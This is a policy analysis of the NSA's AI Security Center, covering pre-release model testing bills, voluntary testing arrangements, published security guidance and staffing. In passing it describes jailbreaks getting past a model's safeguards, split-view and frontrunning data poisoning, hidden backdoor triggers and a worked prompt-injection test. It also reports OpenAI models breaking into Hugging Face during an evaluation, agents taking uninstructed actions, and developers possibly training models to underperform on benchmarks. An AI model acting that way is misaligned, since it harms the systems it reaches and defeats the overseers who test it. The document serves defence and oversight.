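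Section 3 also repeats the intelligence bill's mistake of relying on the revoked Executive Order 14110 for the test-bed's resources. Warner's amendment to section 6504 renumbers a fourth function of the centre, though the law lists only three. The registry provision refers to the wrong subsection for the test-bed. These errors would not be hard to fix, but they suggest that the drafters had not yet checked the text against the law it amends.

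The word "commerce" could cause more trouble. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to about 40 organisations. The heading of section 3 mentions "public release", but the duty does not, so lawyers could argue over whether such a limited release triggers the duty. Internal use by the developer probably would not. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an internal evaluation, so a rule tied to sales would not necessarily have brought them to the centre first.

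Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before release, and the bill does not specify whether a changed version needs another 21 days. Section 3 has no rules on how NSA must store the weights, which of its staff may use them, or when it must delete them.

### What voluntary testing has produced

Governments already test unreleased models by agreement:

| Arrangement | Access | Length of access | Public results |
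|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards or none | Not public | None since the White House stopped publication in June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models that developers choose to share | Varies | Some test reports, and findings in developers' own documents |
| NSA and Mythos Preview | Use of a model that Anthropic withheld from the public | Since April 2026 or earlier, with no public end date | Officials' brief accounts of flaws in classified systems |
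| Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 | Models that NSA's director designates, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None |

The agreements CAISI announced in May allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. CAISI has not published how long it keeps each model or whether it ever receives the weights. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reports that the Republican senator asked the White House to lift the ban on publication. His main example of useful work was CAISI's research on security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download those models, so the example shows little about what CAISI learns from access that only a developer can grant.

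Britain offers a better public example, though an old one. Its institute and the American one jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and published the results in November 2024. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public. A counter-AI centre needs results like this, and the institutes obtained them without any legal power to demand the model.

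Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon, which oversees NSA, had declared the model's developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Nine days later, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that CAISI also had the model but CISA, the civilian agency that warns hospitals and power companies of cyber threats, did not.

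The published findings are dramatic but lack detail. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Warner attributed a stronger claim to NSA's director, that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, SecurityWeek reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, and the official claimed only that Mythos had found flaws. Neither account gives the number of flaws or their severity. The exercise also tested the government's networks rather than Mythos's own resistance to attack,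 which is the centre's subject.

### The June order

The White House order of 2 June formalised voluntary testing. NSA, CISA and the Treasury were to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, and NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered". Developers may then offer those models to the government, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against hackers and dishonest insiders. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval.

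The White House had finished the framework by 4 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that week that the White House had not disclosed the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. Later in August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" but did not name any company that had agreed, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The White House has told developers that the programme excludes open-weight models. This makes the programme simpler to run, but developers cannot correct a mistake in an open-weight model after release, so these models arguably need early testing most.

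One part of the framework, NSA's labelling of models, isn't voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that NSA labels a model through a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order lets officials decide when it is "appropriate" to share assessments with developers. Some secrecy is necessary, because developers could train a model to do badly on published questions. But the government could still give each developer its score, the threshold and a way to appeal.

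### Early warning and stolen weights

Supporters of pre-release testing want to give defenders a head start, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. With three weeks' notice, infrastructure companies could run it on their own systems and start repairs before criminals had it. Accounts of the Mythos exercise are thin, but they suggest that there is plenty to find. However, many hospitals and water companies take longer than three weeks to install an existing fix.

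Opponents can reply that developers already give such warnings. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December 2026 NSA told agencies to upgrade their encryption after AI companies disclosed new findings about how to attack it. NSA did not need any model's weights to issue that warning. Warner answers that the country cannot depend on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs", and he compares mandatory testing with safety standards for drugs and cars, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). He is right that a less careful company might stay silent. But the comparison doesn't fit his own bill well, because section 3 would let a developer release a model whatever the tests found, whereas a drug that fails its trials stays off the market.

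The main security objection is that the centre would hold copies of every frontier model in one place. If five developers each had a 2 percent chance of losing their model's weights to thieves in a given year, thieves would steal an average of 0.1 models a year. If NSA also held copies of all five and had a 1 percent chance of a break-in, the expected loss would rise by half, to 0.15, even though NSA was twice as secure as each developer. A single break-in could also take all five models. These percentages are invented, but the expected loss would rise whatever the real ones are, because NSA's copies would be in addition to the developers' own.

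NSA has lost valuable tools before, including the Windows exploit behind the WannaCry attack. Supporters can fairly answer that it has also guarded secrets for decades and that some developers would be easier to steal from. But Warner's claim that Mythos can break into almost all classified systems within hours weakens his case, because if it is true, the next model would not be safe on those systems.

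### Delay, offensive use and duplication

A three-week delay matters in an industry that replaces its models within months, and a customer who cannot wait may choose a foreign model. But a fixed review period is easier to plan for than a sudden order like the one in June 2026. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. A 21-day review could run alongside a developer's own final tests and add very little delay. However, nothing in section 3 would stop the department from issuing another such order after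 the review ends.

The concern about offensive use is harder to answer. If NSA had a model's weights, it could remove the safeguards and use the model against foreign networks, where the developer couldn't monitor it. The New York Times reported, according to Defense One, that the agency has been evaluating how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. According to a 2026 Small Wars Journal summary of *Financial Times* reporting, about six Anthropic engineers were working at NSA to help it use the model, but nobody had confirmed its use in attacks.

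Spying on those countries is NSA's job, and its defenders can reasonably argue that it should have the best tools. But it can get them by contract, which lets the developer set limits. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, began when the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such limits would have little effect if the law forced developers to hand over their weights for testing and NSA could then use them for anything. Congress should therefore bar NSA from using test copies for operations and make it buy access separately.

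A mandatory programme at NSA would also repeat some of CAISI's work. In May, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were already at odds over who should evaluate models, according to the Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). NSA knows more about hacking, while CAISI has working agreements with developers but does not gather intelligence. Budd wants the two to work together, which seems right. NSA could write the classified cyber tests and CAISI could run them alongside its own, so that developers would need to prepare each model only once. Section 3 gives NIST the risk board and the registry but does not give CAISI access to the models.

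### Testing without collecting the weights

Much of the dispute is about access to a model's weights, which many tests do not need. Defense One explains that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or testing it on classified networks. To measure how well a model hacks, the centre mainly needs to query it with its safeguards off. It needs the weights for a smaller set of questions, such as whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger in the model.

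For those questions, NSA's staff could work at the developer's site. The weights would stay where they are, but the developer might see classified test questions on its own machines. Developer employees with security clearances could supervise the work, or the centre could bring a sealed computer that the developer wipes afterwards while NSA staff watch. A copy in a government building could also work if the weights stay encrypted and the developer holds one of the keys. The key could expire after 30 days, so NSA would need the developer's consent to keep the model longer.

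The NSA's British counterparts said publicly that they had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios. This arrangement let the intelligence service use the model while the developer dealt with a civilian body. The United States could do the same through CAISI if CAISI had a permanent head and enough staff.

Private testers could do some of the pre-release testing. The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July, would let a new Commerce official license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Gottheimer argues that such organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right about intelligence matters,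 but a good private team needs no clearance to test for ordinary attacks such as jailbreaks.

### What should happen after a bad result

Warner's bill provides only for advice, while competing bills go further. Under the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Lawler introduced on 10 November, models would also go to NSA before release, for 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, which gives officials a reason to finish on time.

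The Frontier Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Representative Trahan, one of the act's two main authors, was rewriting it and might proceed without her Republican partner. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models.

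The power to block a release would make the centre's testing matter more, but it would also give developers a strong reason to show testers as little as they can. They have little reason to hide a weakness if the centre only gives advice. A blocking power would also make NSA a regulator of the firms whose help it needs for threat sharing. If Congress wants someone to have that power, it should choose a civilian official who must publish reasons and whose decisions a court can review, and the centre would supply that official with evidence.

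On balance, there is a good case for requiring developers to give the centre early access to their models, but a weak one for requiring them to hand over the weights. A law could require developers to let the centre query a covered model, with its safeguards off, for 21 days. The centre would inspect the weights at the developer's site, and only if the first tests or specific intelligence gave it a reason to. It would have to give the developer written findings before the 21 days ended.

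Legislators could tell fairly soon if such a law was failing, because guidance would regularly arrive after the model was on sale, or developers would start calling new models "updates" to avoid review. A worse sign would be NSA still running its test copies months after the tests had finished.

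## Writing guidance for secure adoption

Most of what outsiders can see of the NSA centre's work is published advice. It usually takes the form of a cybersecurity information sheet, a free document that NSA writes with other agencies and that companies are free to ignore. In April 2024, when it published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the centre planned a series on subjects such as data security, content authenticity, model security and identity management, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. Its main documents up to early December 2026 were:

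| Date | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Running an AI system that somebody else built |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | Protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | AI in systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines |
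| March 2026 | Guidance on the AI supply chain | Data, models, software, hardware and services from outside suppliers |
| April 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Agents |
| May 2026 | Sheet on the Model Context Protocol | A common standard for connecting models to other software |
| September 2026 | Advisory on distillation by China-based AI companies | Copying American models through their answers |
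| October 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | Agents that exceed their instructions during training or tests |

NSA has also published advice about attackers who use AI. One sheet, described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats*, tells organisations to list the devices on their networks, install security patches and use multi-factor authentication. This is sound advice for any network, but it has little to do with counter-AI.

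### Controls for deployment

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* deals with several attacks. BABL AI's *NSA Unveils Comprehensive Guidance for Secure Deployment of AI Systems* lists the main controls. Organisations should verify that model files have not changed and track versions to guard against supply-chain tampering. They should require a login on the interfaces through which other software queries the model, which makes model extraction and privacy attacks harder for outsiders. Logs help staff notice when somebody sends thousands of odd queries, and hardware protections make the weights harder to copy. IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024) also lists a barrier between the AI system and the rest of the network, so that an intruder in one does not automatically get into the other.

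Most of these are ordinary security measures applied to a new kind of software. A specialist interviewed by IT Brew welcomed this because it showed that the basics are "nonnegotiable". She has a point, but input validation, one of those basics, works much less well for language models. A database can reject input that does not fit a fixed format, while a document assistant has to accept almost any text, including text with hidden instructions.

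### Controls for data

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is more specific. It explains two cheap ways to poison data from the web and gives a defence against each.

Some large image collections are only lists of links. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired web addresses that these links point to and puts different images there. Anyone who downloads the collection later gets the attacker's images. An effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. As a defence, the curator publishes a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The user then discards any download whose hash does not match. A matching hash shows that the image is the one the curator listed, but not that it was harmless when it was listed.

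Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a false edit just before Wikipedia copies a page, leaving editors no time to remove it. One analysis found that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest that Wikipedia copy its pages in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for somebody to review them.

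Neither defence works for text collected from the web at large, which has no curator and no original version to compare it with. For pictures with captions, developers can require the same pair to appear on many sites before they accept it, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data if they cannot check it.

Two other pieces of advice in the sheet are weaker. The agencies suggest that a slow change in performance probably means drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs over time, and that an abrupt one probably means poisoning. But a backdoor may cause no visible change until somebody uses the trigger, and an attacker can work slowly. The sheet also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' experiment five months later casts doubt on this advice, because far more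 clean data did not protect the larger models. Extra clean data may still help in some cases, but relying on it alone would be overconfident.

### Controls for agents

According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the 30-page *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* is the first joint cybersecurity guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. TechInformed reported that the agencies tell organisations to start with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. These restrictions limit the damage from prompt injection but do not prevent it. For example, an agent that can read only one folder and cannot send e-mail is of little use to an attacker who wants the rest of the company's files.

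The sheet on the Model Context Protocol covers connections between agents and other programs. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports NSA's warning that securing each program separately is not enough, because an agent chooses its tools as it works and one program may trust another without checking.

The October 2026 practices are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network addresses, and canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. Operators should also have a policy for shutting agents down and check all the barriers before restarting the agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with the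 NSA centre and CAISSI.

These practices cover control incidents, an odd subject for a counter-AI centre. The agencies define these as incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by an attacker's hidden prompt or planted backdoor counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The same barriers would help against control incidents and these attacks, so a company can use one response plan for both.

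### The duty to write guidance against theft

Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires guidance on a harder subject, the theft and sabotage of advanced AI by hostile states. It grew out of the US Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a House bill that Representative LaHood and three colleagues introduced on 11 June 2025. They wanted the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". According to Modern Action's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, the agency would have had to deliver a progress report within 90 days and a final report within 270, with public and classified parts.

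Senators Kelly and Young sponsored a Senate version. According to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, their bill covered theft of model weights and insider threats, and would have required NSA to work with major developers, national laboratories, CAISI and several departments.

Congress kept the subject but dropped most of what would have made the duty enforceable. The enacted text, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces, has no deadline and no required report. NSA "may" work with other agencies, researchers and companies. The guidance must do three things:

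- identify weaknesses in advanced AI, especially those that make it hard to protect from theft or sabotage by a state
- identify the parts of the supply chain and of a model's development that would help a hostile state catch up or would let it compromise AI systems
- set out strategies to identify, protect against, detect, respond to and recover from state cyber threats

Section 6601 amended section 6504, so this guidance is now the third of the centre's four listed functions and the director's open-ended clause is the fourth. Warner's 2026 bill matches the current law in referring to a fourth function, but section 704 of the Senate's intelligence bill still uses the old numbering and needs correcting. Section 6601 also lets the director provide computing resources to researchers and companies that help with the guidance. This optional support is the closest thing to a test-bed in current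 law.

NSA does not seem to have published the guidance. On 2 December 2026, the newest entries on its public list, going back to late July, included nothing presented as the section 6601 guidance. If the House bill's 270-day limit had applied from the day the defence act became law, the final report would have been due on 14 September. The centre's March guidance on the supply chain and September advisory on distillation cover parts of the subject. The section lets the director choose the level of secrecy and the recipients, so NSA may have written a classified version. That could help the few developers with cleared staff, but it would be useless to a start-up with a valuable model and no clearances.

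### What protection against a state requires

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, identifies dozens of methods of attacking model weights and describes five security levels for protecting them. Each level corresponds to a type of attacker, ranging from opportunistic criminals to states. A developer reaches a level when its defences would probably stop that type of attacker.

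| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisation on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
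| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers can start with fairly familiar measures, such as keeping every copy of the weights on a few guarded systems, giving fewer employees access, watching for insider threats and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. Level 5 requires much more, including isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that returns a model's answers without releasing its weights. RAND's researchers thought companies would need years of work and help from national security agencies to reach it.

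Section 6601 is about states, so its guidance has to aim at levels 4 and 5. The controls in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* would probably stop an amateur and hinder a criminal gang, but a state could recruit an administrator who is allowed past them. NSA could add most to what companies already know about defending against states, because it has seen how state hackers work and has long experience protecting secrets from them.

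A spy might also want a developer's methods, not just its model weights. A separate RAND report cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, because developers found better methods. A thief who learned those methods could save years of research. These methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and employees' heads. A useful guide would therefore have to cover hiring, travel and office conversations as well as servers.

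### Orders, contract terms and advice

NSA's director is also the National Manager for national security systems and, until June 2026, could issue binding operational directives, which were standing orders telling agencies how to run those systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) moved the power to set standing rules to the Committee on National Security Systems, whose directives agencies must follow. The committee has four members, representing the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and NSA, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. NSA also supplies the committee's permanent staff, so the agency will probably write many of the first drafts. The committee had until 10 September to decide which of NSA's old directives to keep as its own.

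The director can still issue an emergency directive alone, including for systems that a company operates for an agency. If NSA learned that a widely used model contained a backdoor, for example, it could order agencies to disconnect the model from national security systems that day. The director also keeps authority over encryption for these systems. But NSA now has to persuade the committee before it can make every agency routinely check the hash of every model it installs.

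Another document from the same month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could turn some of the centre's advice into rules. The committee and the budget office had 90 days to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems. NSA, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit a strategy and guidance setting baseline AI security practices, along with standard testing methods. White House officials review both before publication. In early December, NSA's public list had no title that matched either product.

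The Pentagon binds its suppliers through contracts. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act orders it to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, and Lawfare notes that these will become requirements in all relevant contracts. The Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors them, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for AI provisions in the act, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that such requirements give vendors a market incentive to guard against model theft and poisoned data. That seems likely for companies that sell mainly to the armed forces, but a developer with hundreds of millions of ordinary users could decline the contract.

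Everything else is voluntary, so a hospital, a bank or a frontier developer with no relevant government contract can ignore every document in the centre's list. But voluntary advice can become binding later if the committee copies it into a directive or an official writes it into a contract. The centre should therefore write each control so that an inspector could check it. An inspector could check compliance with "Verify the publisher's hash before installing a model and keep the result for two years", but not with "Protect model files".

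### A contractor's document assistant

Suppose a company with 400 employees makes aircraft parts for the armed forces. It wants an assistant that answers questions about 120,000 drawings, contracts and e-mails, some of which contain controlled defence information. It plans to run an open-weight model on its own servers. The company and the figures below are invented.

The threat model comes first, because it shows which guidance to skip. The attacker wants the drawings, not the model, which anyone can download. Most advice on protecting weights is therefore irrelevant unless the company fine-tunes the model on its own files. A foreign intelligence service might send a document with hidden instructions through a hacked supplier, or tamper with the model before the company downloads it. An employee might also use the assistant to find files they aren't allowed to open.

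The company next checks its supplier. The Congressional Research Service reports that section 1532 of the defence act bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without a waiver. The company should ask its contracting officer whether the ban extends to its own tools. It should download the model from the developer's official page and compare the file's hash with the published one. The supply-chain guidance also covers serialisation attacks and malware hidden in model files, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. Some older file formats can run code when opened, so the company should choose a format that stores only numbers and open the file first on an isolated machine.

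*AI Data Security* advises buyers to look for a developer's assurance that the training data contained no data known to be compromised. Many developers of free models will not sign such an assurance. A signed one would cover only poisoned data that somebody had already found, and no scanner can prove that a large language model has no hidden trigger. A buyer may still reasonably use the model, but should record this gap in assurance and design the rest of the system as if the model might be compromised.

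For each of its own documents, the company stores a hash and records who added the file, when, and where it came from. It keeps supplier e-mails apart from internal drawings. NSA and its partners advise treating an AI system's output as no less sensitive than its input, so a summary of a controlled drawing is also controlled. Employees can easily overlook this when they paste a few harmless-looking sentences from a summary into an e-mail.

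Access limits matter most in this case. The assistant should search with the permissions of the person who asks, so that it never retrieves a file that person could not open. It should be able to read files but not edit them, send e-mail, open web pages or display links. For the first two months, the company gives it only public manuals.

Before adding real drawings, the company tests for indirect prompt injection. Its staff write 60 documents with hidden instructions to reveal a made-up code word stored in another file. They ask ten ordinary questions about each document, for a total of 600 runs. The assistant reveals the code word in 48 of them, or 8 percent. The company then strips out invisible text and stops the assistant from opening internal files while it reads a supplier's document. When the company repeats the test, the assistant reveals the code word in 3 runs, or 0.5 percent.

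If employees ask about 50 outside documents a day and one in 1,000 is malicious, the assistant meets a malicious one every 20 working days. If 8 percent of attacks succeed, one would succeed about every 250 working days. At 0.5 percent, it would be one every 4,000. But an attacker can choose how often to try, and even at the lower rate, someone who gets 100 malicious documents in front of the assistant has a 39 percent chance of at least one success. The true rate could also easily be three times higher, since 600 runs are not many and the ten questions about each document are not independent. The company should repeat the test with new attacks whenever it changes the model, and it should keep the most sensitive drawings out of the assistant.

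The logs record the question, the employee who asked it, the files opened, the answer and the model's version. The company keeps them on a system that the assistant cannot reach. It also plants a few decoy drawings that nobody has a reason to open. If one appears in an answer, the security officer gets an alert.

She then switches the assistant off and preserves the model, the logs and the suspect document. Before restarting it, she checks that the access limits and alarms work. Pentagon contracts normally require a company to report a cyber incident that affects controlled defence information within 72 hours. A separate report to the NSA centre would be voluntary but worthwhile, because other contractors may have received the same document.

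### Uptake and failure

There is little public evidence that organisations follow the guidance, or that those that do suffer fewer attacks. NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the October practices, but gave no figures on the use of earlier advice. Law firms explain the documents to clients, which suggests that some companies at least read them. The centre could learn more by asking 50 defence contractors which controls they have installed and which they found too expensive.

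Some of the advice is too general to act on. NSA and its partners concede that they cannot prescribe precise methods for filtering poisoned data out of web-scale collections, and they call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". That is honest, since the research is unsettled. But in the same sheet they tell readers to remove inaccurate information "to the extent feasible", which gives engineers no specific step to take. A worked example with commands and sample results would help more than another principle.

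Guidance also tends to arrive late. Researchers described the two web-poisoning attacks in 2023, two years before the data sheet. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and NSA's advice on it came 18 months later, when many companies had already built products on the protocol. The October practices followed the July break-ins. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga adds that none of the outside organisations affected by such incidents was training or testing an agent at the time, so they fell outside the document's intended audience. Mitiga sells security services, which gives him an interest in finding gaps, but this one is real. A two-page warning within a week, followed by a full sheet months later, would serve readers better than a polished document that comes too late.

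The documents increasingly overlap. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defence act, several of which require new standards or frameworks. NIST is also planning guidance on incidents that involve models, agents, training data and the AI supply chain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The contractor with the document assistant would already need at least four of the centre's documents, none of them written for its exact situation. One remedy would be a single web page that lists the relevant controls from every agency for each task a reader might have, such as "run an open-weight model on your own servers".

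Cost is a separate problem. *AI Data Security* recommends certified storage devices, secure enclaves for processing, quantum-resistant signatures and a signed record of every change. If the contractor needs two specialists for three months to set up its controls, at $250,000 a year each, it would spend $125,000. That is about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $100 million, but about 3 percent for a machine shop with revenue of $4 million. The shop may also have nobody who understands the sheet. It will probably use a public chatbot without telling anyone, which is worse than using an imperfect system with a few good limits.

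NSA offers some free security services to defence contractors, and it could add a ready-made assistant with safe settings or a shared service that checks model files. The centre should also rank its advice, so that a small firm that can afford only three controls knows to limit what the assistant can read, cut off its access to the outside world and keep logs before paying for quantum-resistant signatures.

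## Staffing, overseeing and judging the centre

Section 6504 establishes the NSA centre in law and lists its functions, but provides no staff, money or computers. NSA's director decides those, mostly in secret. The centre's size and budget are not public. In November 2026, NSA's page for the centre gave its aims and location but named no leader.

The last leader on public record seems to be Tahira Mammen. She became acting chief in December 2023, according to *Tahira Mammen*, a profile by INSA, an intelligence-profession association. She joined NSA as a mathematician in 2005 and spent more than a decade in computer network operations. FedScoop's undated profile, *Tahira Mammen*, also describes her as the centre's leader. Neither profile shows who ran the centre in late 2026.

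The people above the centre's chief have changed often. Four people have run NSA since Nakasone announced the centre, including an acting director who served for almost a year after General Timothy Haugh's dismissal in April 2025. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center has had at least three heads. Kristina Walter took over in June 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), and two years later Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026) reported that Bruce Jones would take the post. The Record reported that NSA's cybersecurity directorate got its first permanent chief in roughly a year at about the same time. Each new superior can reconsider how much the centre matters, and an acting chief is poorly placed to argue for more staff.

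### Skilled staff and computing

NSA had shed 2,000 people by December 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). Outside estimates put the agency's workforce at 30,000 to 40,000, so the cut was probably 5 to 7 percent. Nobody has published how many of the people who left worked on AI security. Defense One (2025) described low morale and repeated offers of deferred resignation, which let employees leave on favourable terms. Specialists who can easily find other jobs have the most reason to accept such offers. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) reported Nakasone's warning that more of the workforce is under pressure to retire.

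The top salary on the general federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and a good machine-learning researcher can earn several times that at a frontier developer. A centre cannot match those salaries, but it can pay more for the skills it finds hardest to hire. U.S. Cyber Command, the military command whose head also directs NSA, plans standard incentive pay for each type of work in its cyber teams. The centre could likewise pay a bonus to people who are good at attacking language models, whatever their rank.

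The centre can also lend its own staff to industry. Section 605 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, would create a fellowship for intelligence employees to work at technology companies and then return. They would learn how frontier developers train and protect models, but some would probably stay at the companies for the salary. An agreement to serve two more years in government afterwards would reduce that risk.

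Clearances also make hiring harder, because a good candidate may take another job during the many months it takes to get one. A new researcher could start in the Collaboration Center's unclassified offices, working on public models and published attacks, and see secret reporting once cleared. Some posts may never need a clearance, which would open them to people who do not want one.

Computing can cost nearly as much as staff. If each member of a ten-person research team used eight GPUs all year, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the bill would be about $2.1 million, compared with $2.5 million for staff at $250,000 each. NSA has very large computers, but researchers without clearance cannot use the classified ones. The centre therefore needs its own allocation of unclassified computing, preferably one that other parts of NSA cannot take when demand is high.

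Legislators can learn a lot from a headcount alone. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that CISA had four federal employees and five contractors to hunt for threats and respond to attacks on industrial control systems. A team that small would struggle with two serious attacks at once. Congress could ask the NSA centre for the same figure, broken down by guidance, research and work with companies. Publishing it would reveal little to an adversary, since none of those staff would be spying.

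### A budget line that outsiders can see

Cyber Command publishes at least part of its AI budget. It requested $5 million for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). That money is for military operations, which seem more sensitive than advice for defence contractors. The centre should therefore be able to publish a budget line for its unclassified work and keep any secret work in the classified schedule.

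A visible budget line also makes it harder to cut the centre's funding quietly. If the figure fell from $20 million to $8 million, companies and researchers would notice and could ask why. A centre that depends on outsiders would probably still gain from this visibility overall, even though committees looking for savings can find a small public programme more easily than one inside a larger account.

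### When the director may close the centre

U.S. Congress' *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center* (section 6504(d)) lets the NSA director close the centre once three years have passed since the act became law. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining why. The report must cover the centre's effectiveness, its priority, and "resource trades", meaning what else NSA would do with the money and staff.

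The president signed the act on 23 December 2024, so the earliest closing date is 23 December 2027. To close the centre that day, the director would have to send the report by 23 June 2027. A report sent on 1 September 2027 would delay the closure until at least 1 March 2028.

The committees cannot veto a closure. They could hold hearings during the six months, but Congress would have to pass a law to stop it. The usual route is a ban in December's defence act, which might arrive only days before the earliest closing date, or too late. The committees would do better to ask in early 2027 whether the director was considering closure.

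Under the clause, a director could also effectively close the centre without sending a report, for example by reducing it to three people and a web page. Congress could close this gap by requiring the same report whenever the centre loses more than a third of its staff or budget within a year.

### NSA's reorganisation

The Washington Post first reported NSA's restructuring on 13 September 2026. The same day, Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, cited his own anonymous sources as saying that five "mission centers", including those for AI and cybersecurity, would replace the existing directorates, each with its own chief. General Joshua Rudd, NSA's director, had told the workforce earlier that month and allowed 30 days to make the changes. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported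 that the reorganization was expected to start in October.

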